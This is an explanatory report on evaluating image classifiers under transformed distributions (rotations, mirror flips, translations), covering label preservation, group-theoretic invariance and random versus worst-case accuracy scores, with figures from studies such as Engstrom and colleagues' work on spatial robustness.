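# Transformed distributions in robustness evaluation: rotations, reflections, translations and adversarial perturbations

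## What "out-of-distribution" means for test images

Robustness evaluation measures how well a machine-learning model keeps its accuracy when its inputs change. To test image-recognition models, evaluators often alter ordinary pictures by a known rule, such as a rotation, a mirror flip, a shift of a few pixels or a small change to the pixel values designed to cause an error. They then count the model's mistakes on the altered copies. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) named one of four kinds of data that researchers lump together as "out-of-distribution" "transformed distributions". The altered images described above are the clearest example of this kind.

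### Classifiers, data and accuracy

An image classifier takes an image, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Developers collect images with known labels, the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers (often many millions) until its answers on those images mostly match the labels. A classifier can do well on its training images by memorising them, so developers hold back a separate set of labelled images, the test data. Accuracy is the share of test images the classifier labels correctly.

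Training and test sets usually come from splitting one dataset at random, as described in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The test score can be trusted because the random split more or less guarantees that training and test images are independent draws from the same probability distribution, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). A distribution $P(X, Y)$ over images $X$ and their labels $Y$ specifies how often each sort of image appears and which label goes with it. When the test images are fresh draws from $P$, accuracy on the test set approaches the model's accuracy over the whole of $P$ as the test set grows. With 10,000 test images and a measured accuracy of 95%, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points either way.

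That margin holds only for $P$. The model's error rate on images from a second distribution, $Q$, can be different. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the effect of the shift from $P$ to $Q$ as an extra term on top of ordinary sampling error. Testing on more images from $P$ does not reveal the size of that term. A developer could test a model on ten million upright photographs, get an excellent score, and still not know how it does on tilted ones.

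Real images differ from the training distribution for various ordinary reasons. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes a collector of handwriting samples who discards illegible characters, although real writers still produce them. Lighting, resolution and backgrounds also change. Sometimes the image shows a new kind of object, such as a fox given to a classifier of cats and dogs. Yu and colleagues describe a model trained on photographs that must recognise objects in paintings.

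Experiments on these questions return again and again to the same few datasets:

- MNIST consists of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, only 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck.
- ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its most common version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images.

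The models come in three main types. A convolutional network applies the same small grids of weights at every position in each layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes each patch's features as a weighted mix of features from all the patches, with weights that depend on the image. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so they can classify a picture by comparing it with written labels, including labels they were not specifically trained to recognize.

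### One term for several things

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) data are ordinarily defined as data that come from a different distribution than the training data. Farquhar and Gal call this definition "difference-in-distribution" and criticise it. They argue that researchers use "OOD" ambiguously, so people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

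Published definitions of "out-of-distribution" differ. *Explanation Shift* (2023) defines new data as out-of-distribution when the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, has changed. Tamang and colleagues apply the term when the joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P(X, Y)$, has changed. Suppose the curators of a photo collection change the boundary between "cup" and "mug" and relabel the same images. The relabelled set is out-of-distribution under Tamang and colleagues' definition, but not under the one in *Explanation Shift*, because the images haven't changed.

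Even if everyone agreed on one formula, "different" would be too easy a condition to meet. A test set with 51% cats differs from a training set with 50% cats, but doing well on it would not show that a model is robust. The condition also doesn't specify what changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for agents that learn by trial and error, the OOD label alone does not determine whether the starting conditions, the observations, the workings of the environment or the rewards are different. Similarly, without further detail, "accurate on OOD images" could refer to dimmer photographs or to pencil sketches.

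A worse problem is that "out-of-distribution" covers situations that call for opposite behaviour. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two examples. When the test images shift from natural images to cartoons, the correct labels stay the same, and a good model should still answer "cat" for a cat. When a cat-and-dog model receives a picture of an airplane, it has no correct label to give, so it should decline to answer, or someone should filter out the image beforehand. Good performance in one situation is poor evidence of good performance in the other. Li and colleagues trained a convolutional network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then tried to detect pictures of dogs by how far their internal features lay from those of the training images. The detection score was 0.537, on a scale where 0.5 is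 guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

*From Approximation to Emergence* sets out the usual, more specific statistical terms for what can change. In covariate shift, the images change while the rule linking image to label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. In label shift, the classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. In concept shift, the rule itself changes. These terms help, but usage is still inconsistent. Li and colleagues' paper uses "semantic shift" for the arrival of unseen classes, Tamang and colleagues' survey uses it for any change in $P(Y \mid X)$, and *From Approximation to Emergence* uses it for a change in some hidden factor or instruction.

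Correctly naming the type of shift also isn't enough to show what a model can handle. Li and colleagues class noise, geometric transformations, the move from handwritten to typed characters and the move from photographs to cartoons all as covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that differences within a single type of shift deserve attention, because the risks and suitable remedies vary from one family of changes to another. This seems right for testing image models, since a filter that removes noise doesn't help with an upside-down picture.

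Farquhar and Gal propose separating OOD data into four kinds: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Only these names in the table below are theirs. The images and the remarks about labels are illustrations, for a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs.

| Kind | Illustration | Is there a right answer on the model's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed | A test photograph of a cat, turned by 20 degrees | Yes, the label of the original photograph |
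| Related | A painting of a cat | Yes, but a person has to supply it |
| Complement | A photograph of an airplane | No |
| Synthetic | A cat that a graphics program drew from scratch | Yes, if the program keeps a record of what it drew |

Some test images could fit two rows of the table. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a neural network to redraw existing images so that they looked as different as possible from the originals while still showing the same thing. Each resulting picture starts from an existing image, but a generator produces the new pixels. A rotation, by contrast, follows a rule simple enough to write down in full, and anyone can check what it does to a picture.

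A transformed distribution is naturally compared with the reference distribution, the source of the original images before anyone alters them. The training data often came from this distribution too, but it need not have, and the difference matters more now that many vision-language models learn from enormous collections of web images. Those collections may well include paintings, sketches and sideways photographs. Yu and colleagues raise a related worry, that such pretraining may already have exposed a model to the test data. It can be impossible to establish whether a tilted photo of a cat is outside such a model's training distribution. An evaluator can still compare accuracy on the reference images with accuracy on the same images tilted, and that comparison is informative whatever the model was trained on.

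### Why evaluators alter images they already have

Labels are the expensive part of most datasets, but transformed images need no new labelling. If a photograph shows a cat, the same photograph tilted by 20 degrees still shows a cat, so the copy keeps the label. An evaluator with 10,000 labelled test images can rotate each one by twelve different angles and have 120,000 more labelled images within minutes. To build a test set of paintings that large, people would have to find the paintings and label them.

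The saving depends on the transformation preserving the correct answer, which a simple rule can guarantee. Mukhoti and colleagues' redrawing network had no such rule. They relied instead on an ensemble, a set of classifiers, and trained the network to produce pictures on which the members' predictions agreed. They also discarded generated pictures whose measure of disagreement fell outside a chosen range. But agreement alone shows only that a picture resembles some class on the list, not that it has kept the class of the original. The quality of the test also depends on the classifiers in the ensemble, which may share the weaknesses of the model under test.

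*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the most common mistake with distribution shift is to name the shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is so. For instance, covariate shift is a useful description only if $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed. This can be difficult to check for images from a new source, but for small rotations the evaluator can ensure this in advance by choosing a range of angles within which a person would still give the same label.

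Transforming images also lets evaluators control the size of the change. They can rotate an image by 5 degrees, then 10, then 15, and plot accuracy against the angle to see whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point. Two models that are equally accurate on upright images may differ at 20 degrees. The shift from photographs to paintings has no such scale. Paintings vary in realism, but there is no unit for it, and two evaluators who each collected paintings could end up with tests of quite different difficulty.

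Transformed images also make it easier to identify the cause of an error, because each one can be compared with its original. If a model labels the original correctly and a rotated copy wrongly, the rotation caused the error, either directly or through a side effect such as the blank corners it leaves in the frame. When a wildlife classifier loses accuracy on pictures from a new site, the vegetation, light, camera and mix of species may all differ, and we cannot tell from the drop in accuracy which of them caused it. Mukhoti and colleagues describe datasets of transformed images as a controlled environment for studying specific shifts, and pairing each image with its original provides much of that control.

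*Synbols* (2020) is a tool that generates images of characters with chosen properties, such as rotation and scale. Its images are synthetic, but the logic of the test is the same. The experimenters first measured several types of model under an ordinary random split. They then divided the images so that one property had different distributions in the training and test sets. When that property was rotation, every type of model lost at least 5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the random split. Because the experimenters had set the rotation, they knew where to look for the cause. They also built a subtler split that would be very hard to find in a set of photographs. Each property on its own had a similar distribution in both sets, but whole regions of the combinations were missing. For example, the training set might include many small characters and many tilted ones, but none that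 were both small and tilted.

Testing on transformed images covers only the changes that the evaluator specified. As Mukhoti and colleagues point out, the set of possible OOD inputs is infinite, since any point outside the training distribution qualifies, and an evaluator can program only a limited number of rules. Passing a test on rotations up to 30 degrees doesn't show that a model can handle fog or rotations of 45 degrees. Yu and colleagues find that most image datasets for OOD testing cover a single kind of shift, which limits what evaluators can learn from them, and that no training method has yet brought large gains across all kinds. Only experiments can show whether results on altered images carry over to images that people collect in the ordinary way.

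The rules evaluators choose also don't represent the range of things that go wrong in practice. Evaluators test rotations and shifts partly because these take only a line or two of code. One of Tamang and colleagues' examples of covariate shift is a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when the training pictures showed dogs on grass. Rules that only move pixels can't add a raincoat. An image generator could, but the evaluator would again have to check that the picture still shows what it should.

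As a modest remedy, Farquhar and Gal offer researchers a template for stating carefully which distribution shifts their work considers. Researchers could then report "87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images under random rotations of up to 30 degrees" (an invented figure) instead of "robust to out-of-distribution data".

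## What a transformed distribution is

To sample from a transformed distribution, an evaluator first draws an image $x$ with label $y$ from the reference distribution $P$. The evaluator then draws a parameter $t$, such as an angle, from a stated distribution $Q$, independently of the image. A rule $T_t$, such as "rotate by $t$ degrees about the centre", changes the image but not the label, so the resulting sample is $(T_t(x), y)$. The transformation family is the set of these rules over a stated range of $t$.

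### The definition as a pushforward

Passing random draws through a function produces a new distribution over the outputs, which mathematicians call the pushforward of the old one. For any set $A$ of labelled images, the transformed distribution $P'$ has

$$P'(A) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P,\; t\sim Q}\big[(T_t(x), y) \in A\big].$$

The probability of an image under $P'$ is therefore the total probability of all the ways to produce it. Suppose $P$ contains only two images, a cat facing left (60% of draws) and its mirror image (40%), and $Q$ flips the image half the time. We get the left-facing cat by drawing it and not flipping it, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or by drawing its mirror image and flipping it, with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Its probability under $P'$ is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

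*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same construction to write reliability requirements for vision software, but keeps each original image paired with its altered copy. In this report's notation, a pair $(x, x')$ has probability $P(x)$ times the total probability of the settings $t$ for which $T_t(x) = x'$. Discarding the originals leaves altered copies distributed according to $P'$.

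The transformation leaves labels unchanged, so $P'$ has the same proportion of cats as $P$, and accuracy can't fall merely because a difficult class has become more common. Labelling mistakes also carry over, so if an evaluator makes twelve transformed copies of a mislabelled photograph, all twelve are mislabelled too.

The formula alone does not distinguish transformed distributions from other shifts. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) cites Brenier's theorem, by which, under mild assumptions, for any two distributions over inputs, some function turns the first into the second. So in principle some function turns the distribution of photographs into the distribution of paintings, but nobody can write it down or say what it does to the label of a particular picture. For a transformed distribution, the evaluator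 has to state the rule and fix $Q$ in advance, which excludes perturbations that an attacker chooses after seeing the image and the model.

### The choices that fix a test

The name "rotated MNIST" alone does not specify which test was used. *Polar Transformer Networks*, a paper on a network designed to cope with rotation, describes four considerably different datasets of rotated handwritten digits, all made from MNIST.

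| Dataset | Rotation | Scaling | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Any angle | None | Unchanged |
| MNIST R | −90 to 90 degrees | None | Unchanged |
| MNIST RTS | −45 to 45 degrees | 0.7 to 1.2 times | Shifted within a 42 × 42 black canvas |
| SIM2MNIST | Any angle | 1 to 2.4 times | Anywhere in a 96 × 96 image |

*Polar Transformer Networks* (2017) reports that an ordinary convolutional network, trained on images transformed in the same way as the test images, had an error rate of 0.62% on MNIST RTS and 11.73% on SIM2MNIST. SIM2MNIST's smaller training set, with 10,000 images instead of 60,000, also contributed to the gap. Still, a reader told only that a network "handles transformed digits" could expect either error rate.

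The distribution over parameters matters as much as the range. If $Q$ is uniform between −30 and 30 degrees, a third of the images turn by less than 10 degrees, and these easier cases raise the average accuracy. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) instead uses six fixed angles, from 15 to 90 degrees in steps of 15, with 10,000 test digits at each, which gives a separate accuracy for each angle. $Q$ can also leave some images unchanged. In a scheme for learning useful transformations, Chatzipantazis, Pertigkiozolou and colleagues (2021) give each type of transformation a probability of being applied and a maximum size.

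Setting the range takes judgement, but Hu and colleagues based part of the decision on an experiment. They asked about 2,000 people to recognise cars in pictures altered in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes of brightness, and estimated how much change people tolerate before their performance suffers. They measured the change by a score of visible damage, because the same increase in brightness can help with a dark photograph and hurt with a bright one. For artificial frost, the tolerated range ran up to 0.84 on a scale where 0 means no visible loss of quality. The score suits changes such as noise, blur and colour, but setting a limit on rotations from human performance would require a similar experiment with angles.

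When a test combines several transformations, their order matters. If an object at the centre of the frame is shifted 10 pixels to the right and the image is then rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise about its centre, the object ends up 10 pixels above the centre. If the rotation comes first, the object ends up 10 pixels to the right of the centre. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) therefore defines a combined transformation as an ordered sequence of operations, each with its magnitude. With 211 operation-magnitude pairs to choose from, there are about nine million sequences of length three.

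The last choices are easy to overlook because software usually makes them by default. To rotate a digital image, a program finds the point in the old image that corresponds to each pixel of the new one and looks up its colour. After a quarter-turn, that point is the centre of an old pixel, but after a 20-degree turn it usually lies between pixel centres. The program then interpolates, which means it either takes the colour of the nearest pixel or averages the neighbours, which blurs fine detail. Some points lie outside the old image, and the program has to fill those pixels with black, a copy of the nearest edge, or a reflection of the picture. Rotating a square image by 30 degrees within its own frame leaves about 15% of the frame to fill, or about 158 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

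### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

Exactly eight transformations fit a square image back into its own frame: leaving it alone, rotating it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and mirroring it left to right before doing any of those four things. Applying any two in succession has the same effect as applying one of the eight. Each also has an inverse among the eight. A 90-degree rotation undoes a 270-degree rotation in the same direction, and each of the four that involve mirroring undoes itself. A set of transformations that contains the identity (leaving the image alone), every composition of its members and an inverse for each member is a group, as *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) uses the term.

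The orbit of an image is the set of all images that the group's transformations can produce from it. Most photographs have eight images in their orbit under the turns and flips above. A picture with perfect left-right symmetry has at most four, and a plain grey square has one. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) explains that every image in an orbit has the same orbit, so a group divides all possible images into sets that don't overlap.

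Rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction do not form a group. They include the identity, and each has an inverse, but two 20-degree turns make a 40-degree turn, which is outside the range. Adding the missing compositions eventually brings in every angle. On a pixel grid, even the full set of rotations is only approximately a group, because turning an image by 20 degrees and back blurs it slightly and cuts off its corners. Crops are more clearly not a group, because no transformation can restore the part that was cut away.

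A model $f$ is invariant to a transformation $g$ if transforming the input leaves the output the same, and equivariant if the output changes in a known, matching way:

$$\text{invariance: } f(T_g x) = f(x), \qquad \text{equivariance: } f(T_g x) = T'_g f(x).$$

Here $T'_g$ is the matching change in the output. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ leaves the output unchanged. If a photograph of a cat shifts 10 pixels to the right, a program that draws a box around the cat should shift the box with it, so the program should be equivariant. A program that only outputs the label "cat" should be invariant. Cohen and Welling consider equivariance more useful for a network's internal features, because a network whose features are already invariant cannot detect whether they are in the right arrangement. It might detect two eyes and a nose, but not whether the nose is between and below the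 eyes.

A classifier can be invariant without being accurate. One that answers "cat" to every image is invariant to every transformation. Exact invariance to small rotations can also imply invariance to large ones. If a digit classifier gives the same answer to *every* image and to that image rotated by up to 30 degrees, its answer cannot change over a series of 30-degree rotations. A classifier that labels an upright 6 correctly must therefore still answer "6" after six such rotations, when the digit is upside down and looks like a 9. An evaluator can avoid this by requiring invariance only for certain starting images. Shao and colleagues define invariance relative to a set of natural images. For digits, an evaluator can require the same answer for an upright 6 and its 30-degree copy, without requiring anything about further rotations of the copy.

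### Checking that the label still fits

The definition assigns the original label $y$ to the new image, but that label may no longer be correct. A transformation is label-preserving if the correct answer for $T_t(x)$ is still $y$. Otherwise, the test contains wrong labels, and the usual error count doesn't distinguish them from wrong predictions. For example, an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label "6", so a person who reads it correctly as "9" is marked wrong, while a model that answers "6" is marked right.

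Whether rotation preserves a digit's label depends on the range of angles and how the digits are written, as 6 and 9 show. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) describes digit recognition as invariant to rotation only up to a point, since people's handwriting and the way they hold the paper tilt digits by moderate amounts, whereas a half-turn changes a 6 into a 9. If rotations go both ways, labels can conflict well before 180 degrees. In a typeface where the 9 is exactly an upside-down 6, a 6 turned a quarter-turn to the left looks identical to a 9 turned a quarter-turn to the right. If all angles are equally likely and the ten digits are equally common, no classifier can do better than guess between 6 and 9 in this typeface. These two digits make up a fifth of the images, so the highest possible accuracy is 90%.

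House numbers come close to this case. *Polar Transformer Networks* includes an experiment on photographs of street numbers, whose printed 6s and 9s are usually indistinguishable after rotation. A standard 32-layer convolutional network had an error rate of 2.25% on the ordinary pictures and 9.83% on the rotated ones. With the 6s and 9s removed from the data, the rates were 2.09% and 5.39%, so rotation added less than half as much error. Having fewer classes makes any task a little easier, but the error on unrotated pictures hardly changed, so most of the difference probably came from images whose digit could not be determined after rotation. *CyCNN* (2020) merges 6 and 9 into one class for the house numbers for the same reason, but keeps them separate for MNIST, where handwriting gives the two digits different shapes.

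Mirror flips cause similar problems with writing. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms* (2022) treats flips as safe for ordinary object recognition but potentially unsafe for digits and text. *Testing for Geometric Invariance and Equivariance* (2022) counts 0, 1 and 8 as keeping their identity in a mirror and the other seven digits as losing it, just as a mirrored "p" becomes a "q". People can often read mirrored text, though slowly. An evaluator has to decide whether the label "3" means "the digit this once was" or "a correctly written 3", because that determines whether a mirrored 3 is still a "3".

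A transformed image can still be useful if its label changes. Jayasinghe, Hemachandra and colleagues (2021), in *CeyMo*, collected photographs of road markings and had far fewer left arrows (162) than right arrows (352). They flipped images with arrows to get more examples of the rarer signs, since a mirrored right arrow is a valid left arrow. The correct label changes in a known way, so this is a case for equivariance instead of invariance. A diamond marking keeps its label when flipped, but they did not flip images containing "slow", bus lane or cycle lane markings, because these lose their meaning when mirrored and match no label on the list.

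Ignoring such differences can reduce a model's accuracy. In *CURE-TSR* (2017), a study of traffic-sign recognition, adding flipped signs to the training data lowered average accuracy by more than 6.5%, mainly because many signs are asymmetric. The models became more likely to confuse "no stopping" with "no parking".

A translation can move the object out of the frame. An image of a cat shifted 5 pixels to the left still shows a cat, but a large enough shift leaves only the tail in the frame, and a larger one leaves an empty lawn with the label "cat". There is no sharp boundary between these extremes. *Synbols*, the generator of character images, places each symbol by default within one unit of the centre in each direction. Widening this range to two units pushes some symbols partly over the border. One remedy is to enlarge the canvas first, as in MNIST RTS, where the 28-pixel digit images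 move within a 42-pixel frame.

Volpi and Murino state the label-preservation condition formally: an oracle that always knows the correct answer should give the same answer before and after the transformation, for every image in the set. They acknowledge that their method does not enforce this condition. They rely on mild operations, such as changes of contrast and brightness, and on short sequences of them. Most tests on transformed images similarly assume that the labels are preserved. This assumption is reasonable for small rotations of animals, but weaker when the range of transformations is larger or the classes depend on orientation. Hu and colleagues' experiment replaces the oracle with human viewers, whom an evaluator can actually consult. However, it measures the limit on average across a set of images, so it can still admit a few that have become unreadable.

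The limit also depends on the task. In a dataset that Singhal (2023) uses in *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance wise Invariance*, upright and upside-down pictures of the same video-game character belong to different classes. Turning a picture upside down therefore makes its label wrong, although it would not if the task were to name the character.

### When a transformed image is out of distribution

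The transformed distribution $P'$ can be the same as $P$. In the example of the two cats, if left-facing and right-facing pictures had been equally common, flipping half of them would have left the distribution unchanged. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) base their theory in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* on this case. They consider groups of transformations that leave the distribution of a random labelled image unchanged, exactly or approximately. Left-right flips approximately preserve the distribution of animal photographs, since a cat is about as likely to face one way as the other, though photographs and their mirror images differ in subtle statistical ways.

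When the original and transformed distributions match exactly, every classifier has the same average accuracy on both, even if it is not invariant. For example, if a model recognises cats only when they face left, and half of all cats face left, it recognises half of them both before and after the images are flipped. Its average accuracy stays the same, but its answer changes for every cat photograph. These changes can be found by comparing the model's answers on each image and its flipped copy, not from average accuracy alone.

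In other cases the transformed images are possible under $P$ but uncommon. Shao and colleagues distinguish transformed images inside the support of the natural data (the images that could occur in it) from those outside it. Their example is a collection of car photographs that includes small tilts but no upside-down cars. Handwritten digits tilt naturally, so rotating MNIST digits by 10 degrees mostly makes a familiar kind of image more frequent. For this reason *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* uses computer-generated digits instead of MNIST. Its training digits are all upright and vary only by a small random shift in position, so even a 15-degree tilt is new to the model.

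An image can also be new because of how the program made it. A photographer who tilts the camera by 20 degrees gets a tilted cat with grass right up to the corners. A program that rotates an upright photograph by 20 degrees may leave four black triangles, which no camera would produce. The training images may include similar tilts but no such triangles (the next section covers how much the filling of the corners matters). To avoid the triangles in the rotated house numbers, *Polar Transformer Networks* cuts each digit out of a larger photograph, so that real wall fills the corners. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, transform a cut-out object first and then paste it onto an untransformed background.

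A test can also contain unfamiliar rotations without anyone transforming an image, as in the "stratified" splits in *Synbols*. The generator keeps the angles within a readable range, and the experimenters sort the images by angle. The fifth of the images at one end of the range becomes the validation set (the images for choosing training settings), the fifth at the other end becomes the test set, and the rest are for training. A 12-layer convolutional network that scored 95.4% under a random split scored 82.4% under this one. Sorting by size or horizontal position instead lowered its accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. When the network trained on randomly rotated, shifted, stretched and recoloured copies, the drop from rotation was smaller, from 97.2% under the random split to 92.0% under the rotation split.

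The drop comes from a different comparison than a rotation test makes, although the results look similar. A test on a transformed distribution compares one trained model's results on two versions of the same images. The stratified split compares two separately trained models on different images, so a misread character has no upright original to compare it with. The stratified test is also difficult only because of what training left out. The same image of a steeply slanted letter resembles the training images in a random split but not those in the stratified split. Rotating a fixed test set by a stated rule produces the same test for both models, and training affects only how well each model does on it.

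## Scoring a model on a transformation family

Running a classifier on transformed copies of test images produces a table of answers, with one row per image and one column per transformation. The three common scores computed from this table are random accuracy, worst-case accuracy and consistency. The same network can score 61% on one and 3% on another.

### Three scores from one table

In this invented example, a classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog" receives four photographs, each at five angles. The five copies of a photograph form ten pairs, and the last column counts the pairs that get the same answer.

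| Photograph | −30° | −15° | 0° | 15° | 30° | Correct answers | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cat) | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| B (dog) | dog | dog | dog | dog | cat | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| C (cat) | dog | dog | cat | dog | cat | 2 of 5 | 4 of 10 |
| D (dog) | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

Random accuracy is the chance of a correct answer when the evaluator draws one transformation per image at random. With all five angles equally likely, it is 11 out of 20, or 55%. Worst-case accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier gets right at every angle, which is 25% because only A qualifies. Consistency is the share of pairs that agree, which is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

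For $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $m$ transformations $T_j$ with probabilities $q_j$, the formulas are

$$\text{random accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j\,\mathbf{1}[f(T_j x_i)=y_i],$$

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\,\mathbf{1}[f(T_j x_i)=y_i],$$

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j<k}\mathbf{1}[f(T_j x_i)=f(T_k x_i)],$$

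where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed random accuracy over the same family. For each image, random accuracy is an average of zeros and ones, while worst-case accuracy is the smallest of them, and an average is never below its smallest member. This bound does not apply across different families, so random accuracy over rotations of up to 30 degrees can easily be lower than worst-case accuracy over rotations of up to 5 degrees.

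Worst-case accuracy can also be lower than the accuracy at the worst single angle. In the example, accuracy is at least 50% at every angle, but the model misclassifies B and C at different angles, and a photograph misclassified at any angle counts as wrong in the worst-case score.

Consistency, like invariance, doesn't measure whether answers are right. The classifier in the table mislabels photograph D five times, and the photograph still contributes ten agreeing pairs. The constant classifier, which always answers "cat", has a consistency of 100%. Its random and worst-case accuracy are both 50% here because half the photographs show cats. That worst-case accuracy is higher than the table classifier's, which would be unlikely with a thousand classes instead of two.

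Because measuring consistency requires no labels, evaluators can also measure it in models that don't classify. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn an image into a vector, a list of numbers that other programs use. For each image, the paper measures the radius of the smallest ball containing the vectors of all the image's altered copies. It tests changes such as compression and blur, but not rotations or shifts.

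They also set out properties that a robustness score should have. One is monotonicity, which means that widening the range of transformations should never raise a model's score. Worst-case accuracy has this property, but random accuracy doesn't. In the table, adding the other three angles to −30 and −15 degrees raises random accuracy from 50% to 55% and lowers worst-case accuracy from 50% to 25%.

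### Rotations and shifts on standard networks

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, showed that a model's accuracy can be far lower on worst-case transformations than on random ones. The paper appeared at a conference in 2019, and its results describe convolutional networks of that period, not current models.

The family combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 pixels for ImageNet). Engstrom and colleagues rotated each image, then shifted it, and filled the gaps with black pixels. To approximate the worst case, they tried every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 versions of each image. An image counted as correct only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly.

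| Accuracy of the standard network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed images | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.80% | 66.17% | 60.42% |
| Grid, rotations only | 70.98% | 24.71% | 44.98% |
| Grid, rotations and shifts together | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, the network classified about three in five randomly transformed images correctly, but it classified fewer than 3% of the images correctly under every transformation in the grid. On MNIST, shifts alone lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points and rotations alone by about 28, but together they lowered it by 73, so testing the two separately would have missed most of the failures.

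Grid accuracy counts an image as an error whether the model fails at one of the 775 grid points or at all of them. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few bad grid points, but a substantial fraction failed at 20% or more of the grid points. Random accuracy reflects that difference. It suits cases like a camera mounted slightly crooked, while worst-case accuracy suits an attacker who can try many positions, or any use in which one bad angle is enough to cause harm.

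### Searching for the worst transformation

A grid search takes 775 runs of the network per image, so Engstrom and colleagues also tried two searches that need less computation. Worst-of-10 tries ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Gradient search starts from a random rotation and shift and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most increases the loss, which measures how badly the network does on the correct label. Gradient search took 200 steps and needed access to the network's internals, while the other two searches needed only its outputs.

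| Accuracy that remains after the search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

A better search for the worst-case transformation finds a lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search lowered accuracy about as much as one randomly drawn transformation. An evaluator who relied on gradient search would have reported a worst-case accuracy of 63% for a CIFAR-10 network whose true worst-case accuracy was below 3%.

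Gradient search often misses the rotations and translations that cause errors because the loss, plotted against the angle and the shift, has many separate peaks, most of them too low to change the network's answer. The search climbs the nearest peak and stops there. On MNIST the loss has fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction to follow. The angles that cause errors are also scattered, so a network may be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 12 and right again at 14. Gradient search works well for small changes to pixel values because, as earlier work found, different peaks there tend to have similar heights.

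Ten random draws did much better but still missed many failures. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 61% chance of being classified correctly on each draw, independently of the other draws, only about 0.7% would be classified correctly on all ten. The actual figure was 20%, because the model fails on some images under many transformations and on others under very few. Finding the rare failures takes many more draws, so a worst-of-$k$ score is hard to interpret without the value of $k$.

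Liu and colleagues found that equally spaced settings are more efficient than random ones. For JPEG compression, about five equally spaced settings gave nearly the full spread of a model's output vectors, while random sampling needed at least twenty. So few settings may not be enough for rotations, because the angles at which a model does badly can fall between them.

### How the borders affect the score

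Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the networks failed because parts of the images had left the frame. They placed each image on a larger black canvas and trained new networks on the enlarged images. Grid accuracy was still only 6.55% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it was 15.38%, lower than without the larger canvas. Cropping therefore doesn't explain the failures.

The filling itself affected accuracy. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, they trained networks on randomly rotated and shifted images, filling the gaps either with black or with a mirror image of the picture. The network trained with black borders had a grid accuracy of 59.87% on images with black borders and 40.55% on images with mirrored ones. The network trained with mirrored borders scored 41.46% with black borders and 53.95% with mirrored ones. A network trained on both, chosen at random for each image, scored 56.95%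 and 52.60%. Two laboratories could test the same network on the same rotations and shifts and get results nearly 20 percentage points apart, only because their software fills the gaps differently.

### What training and voting changed

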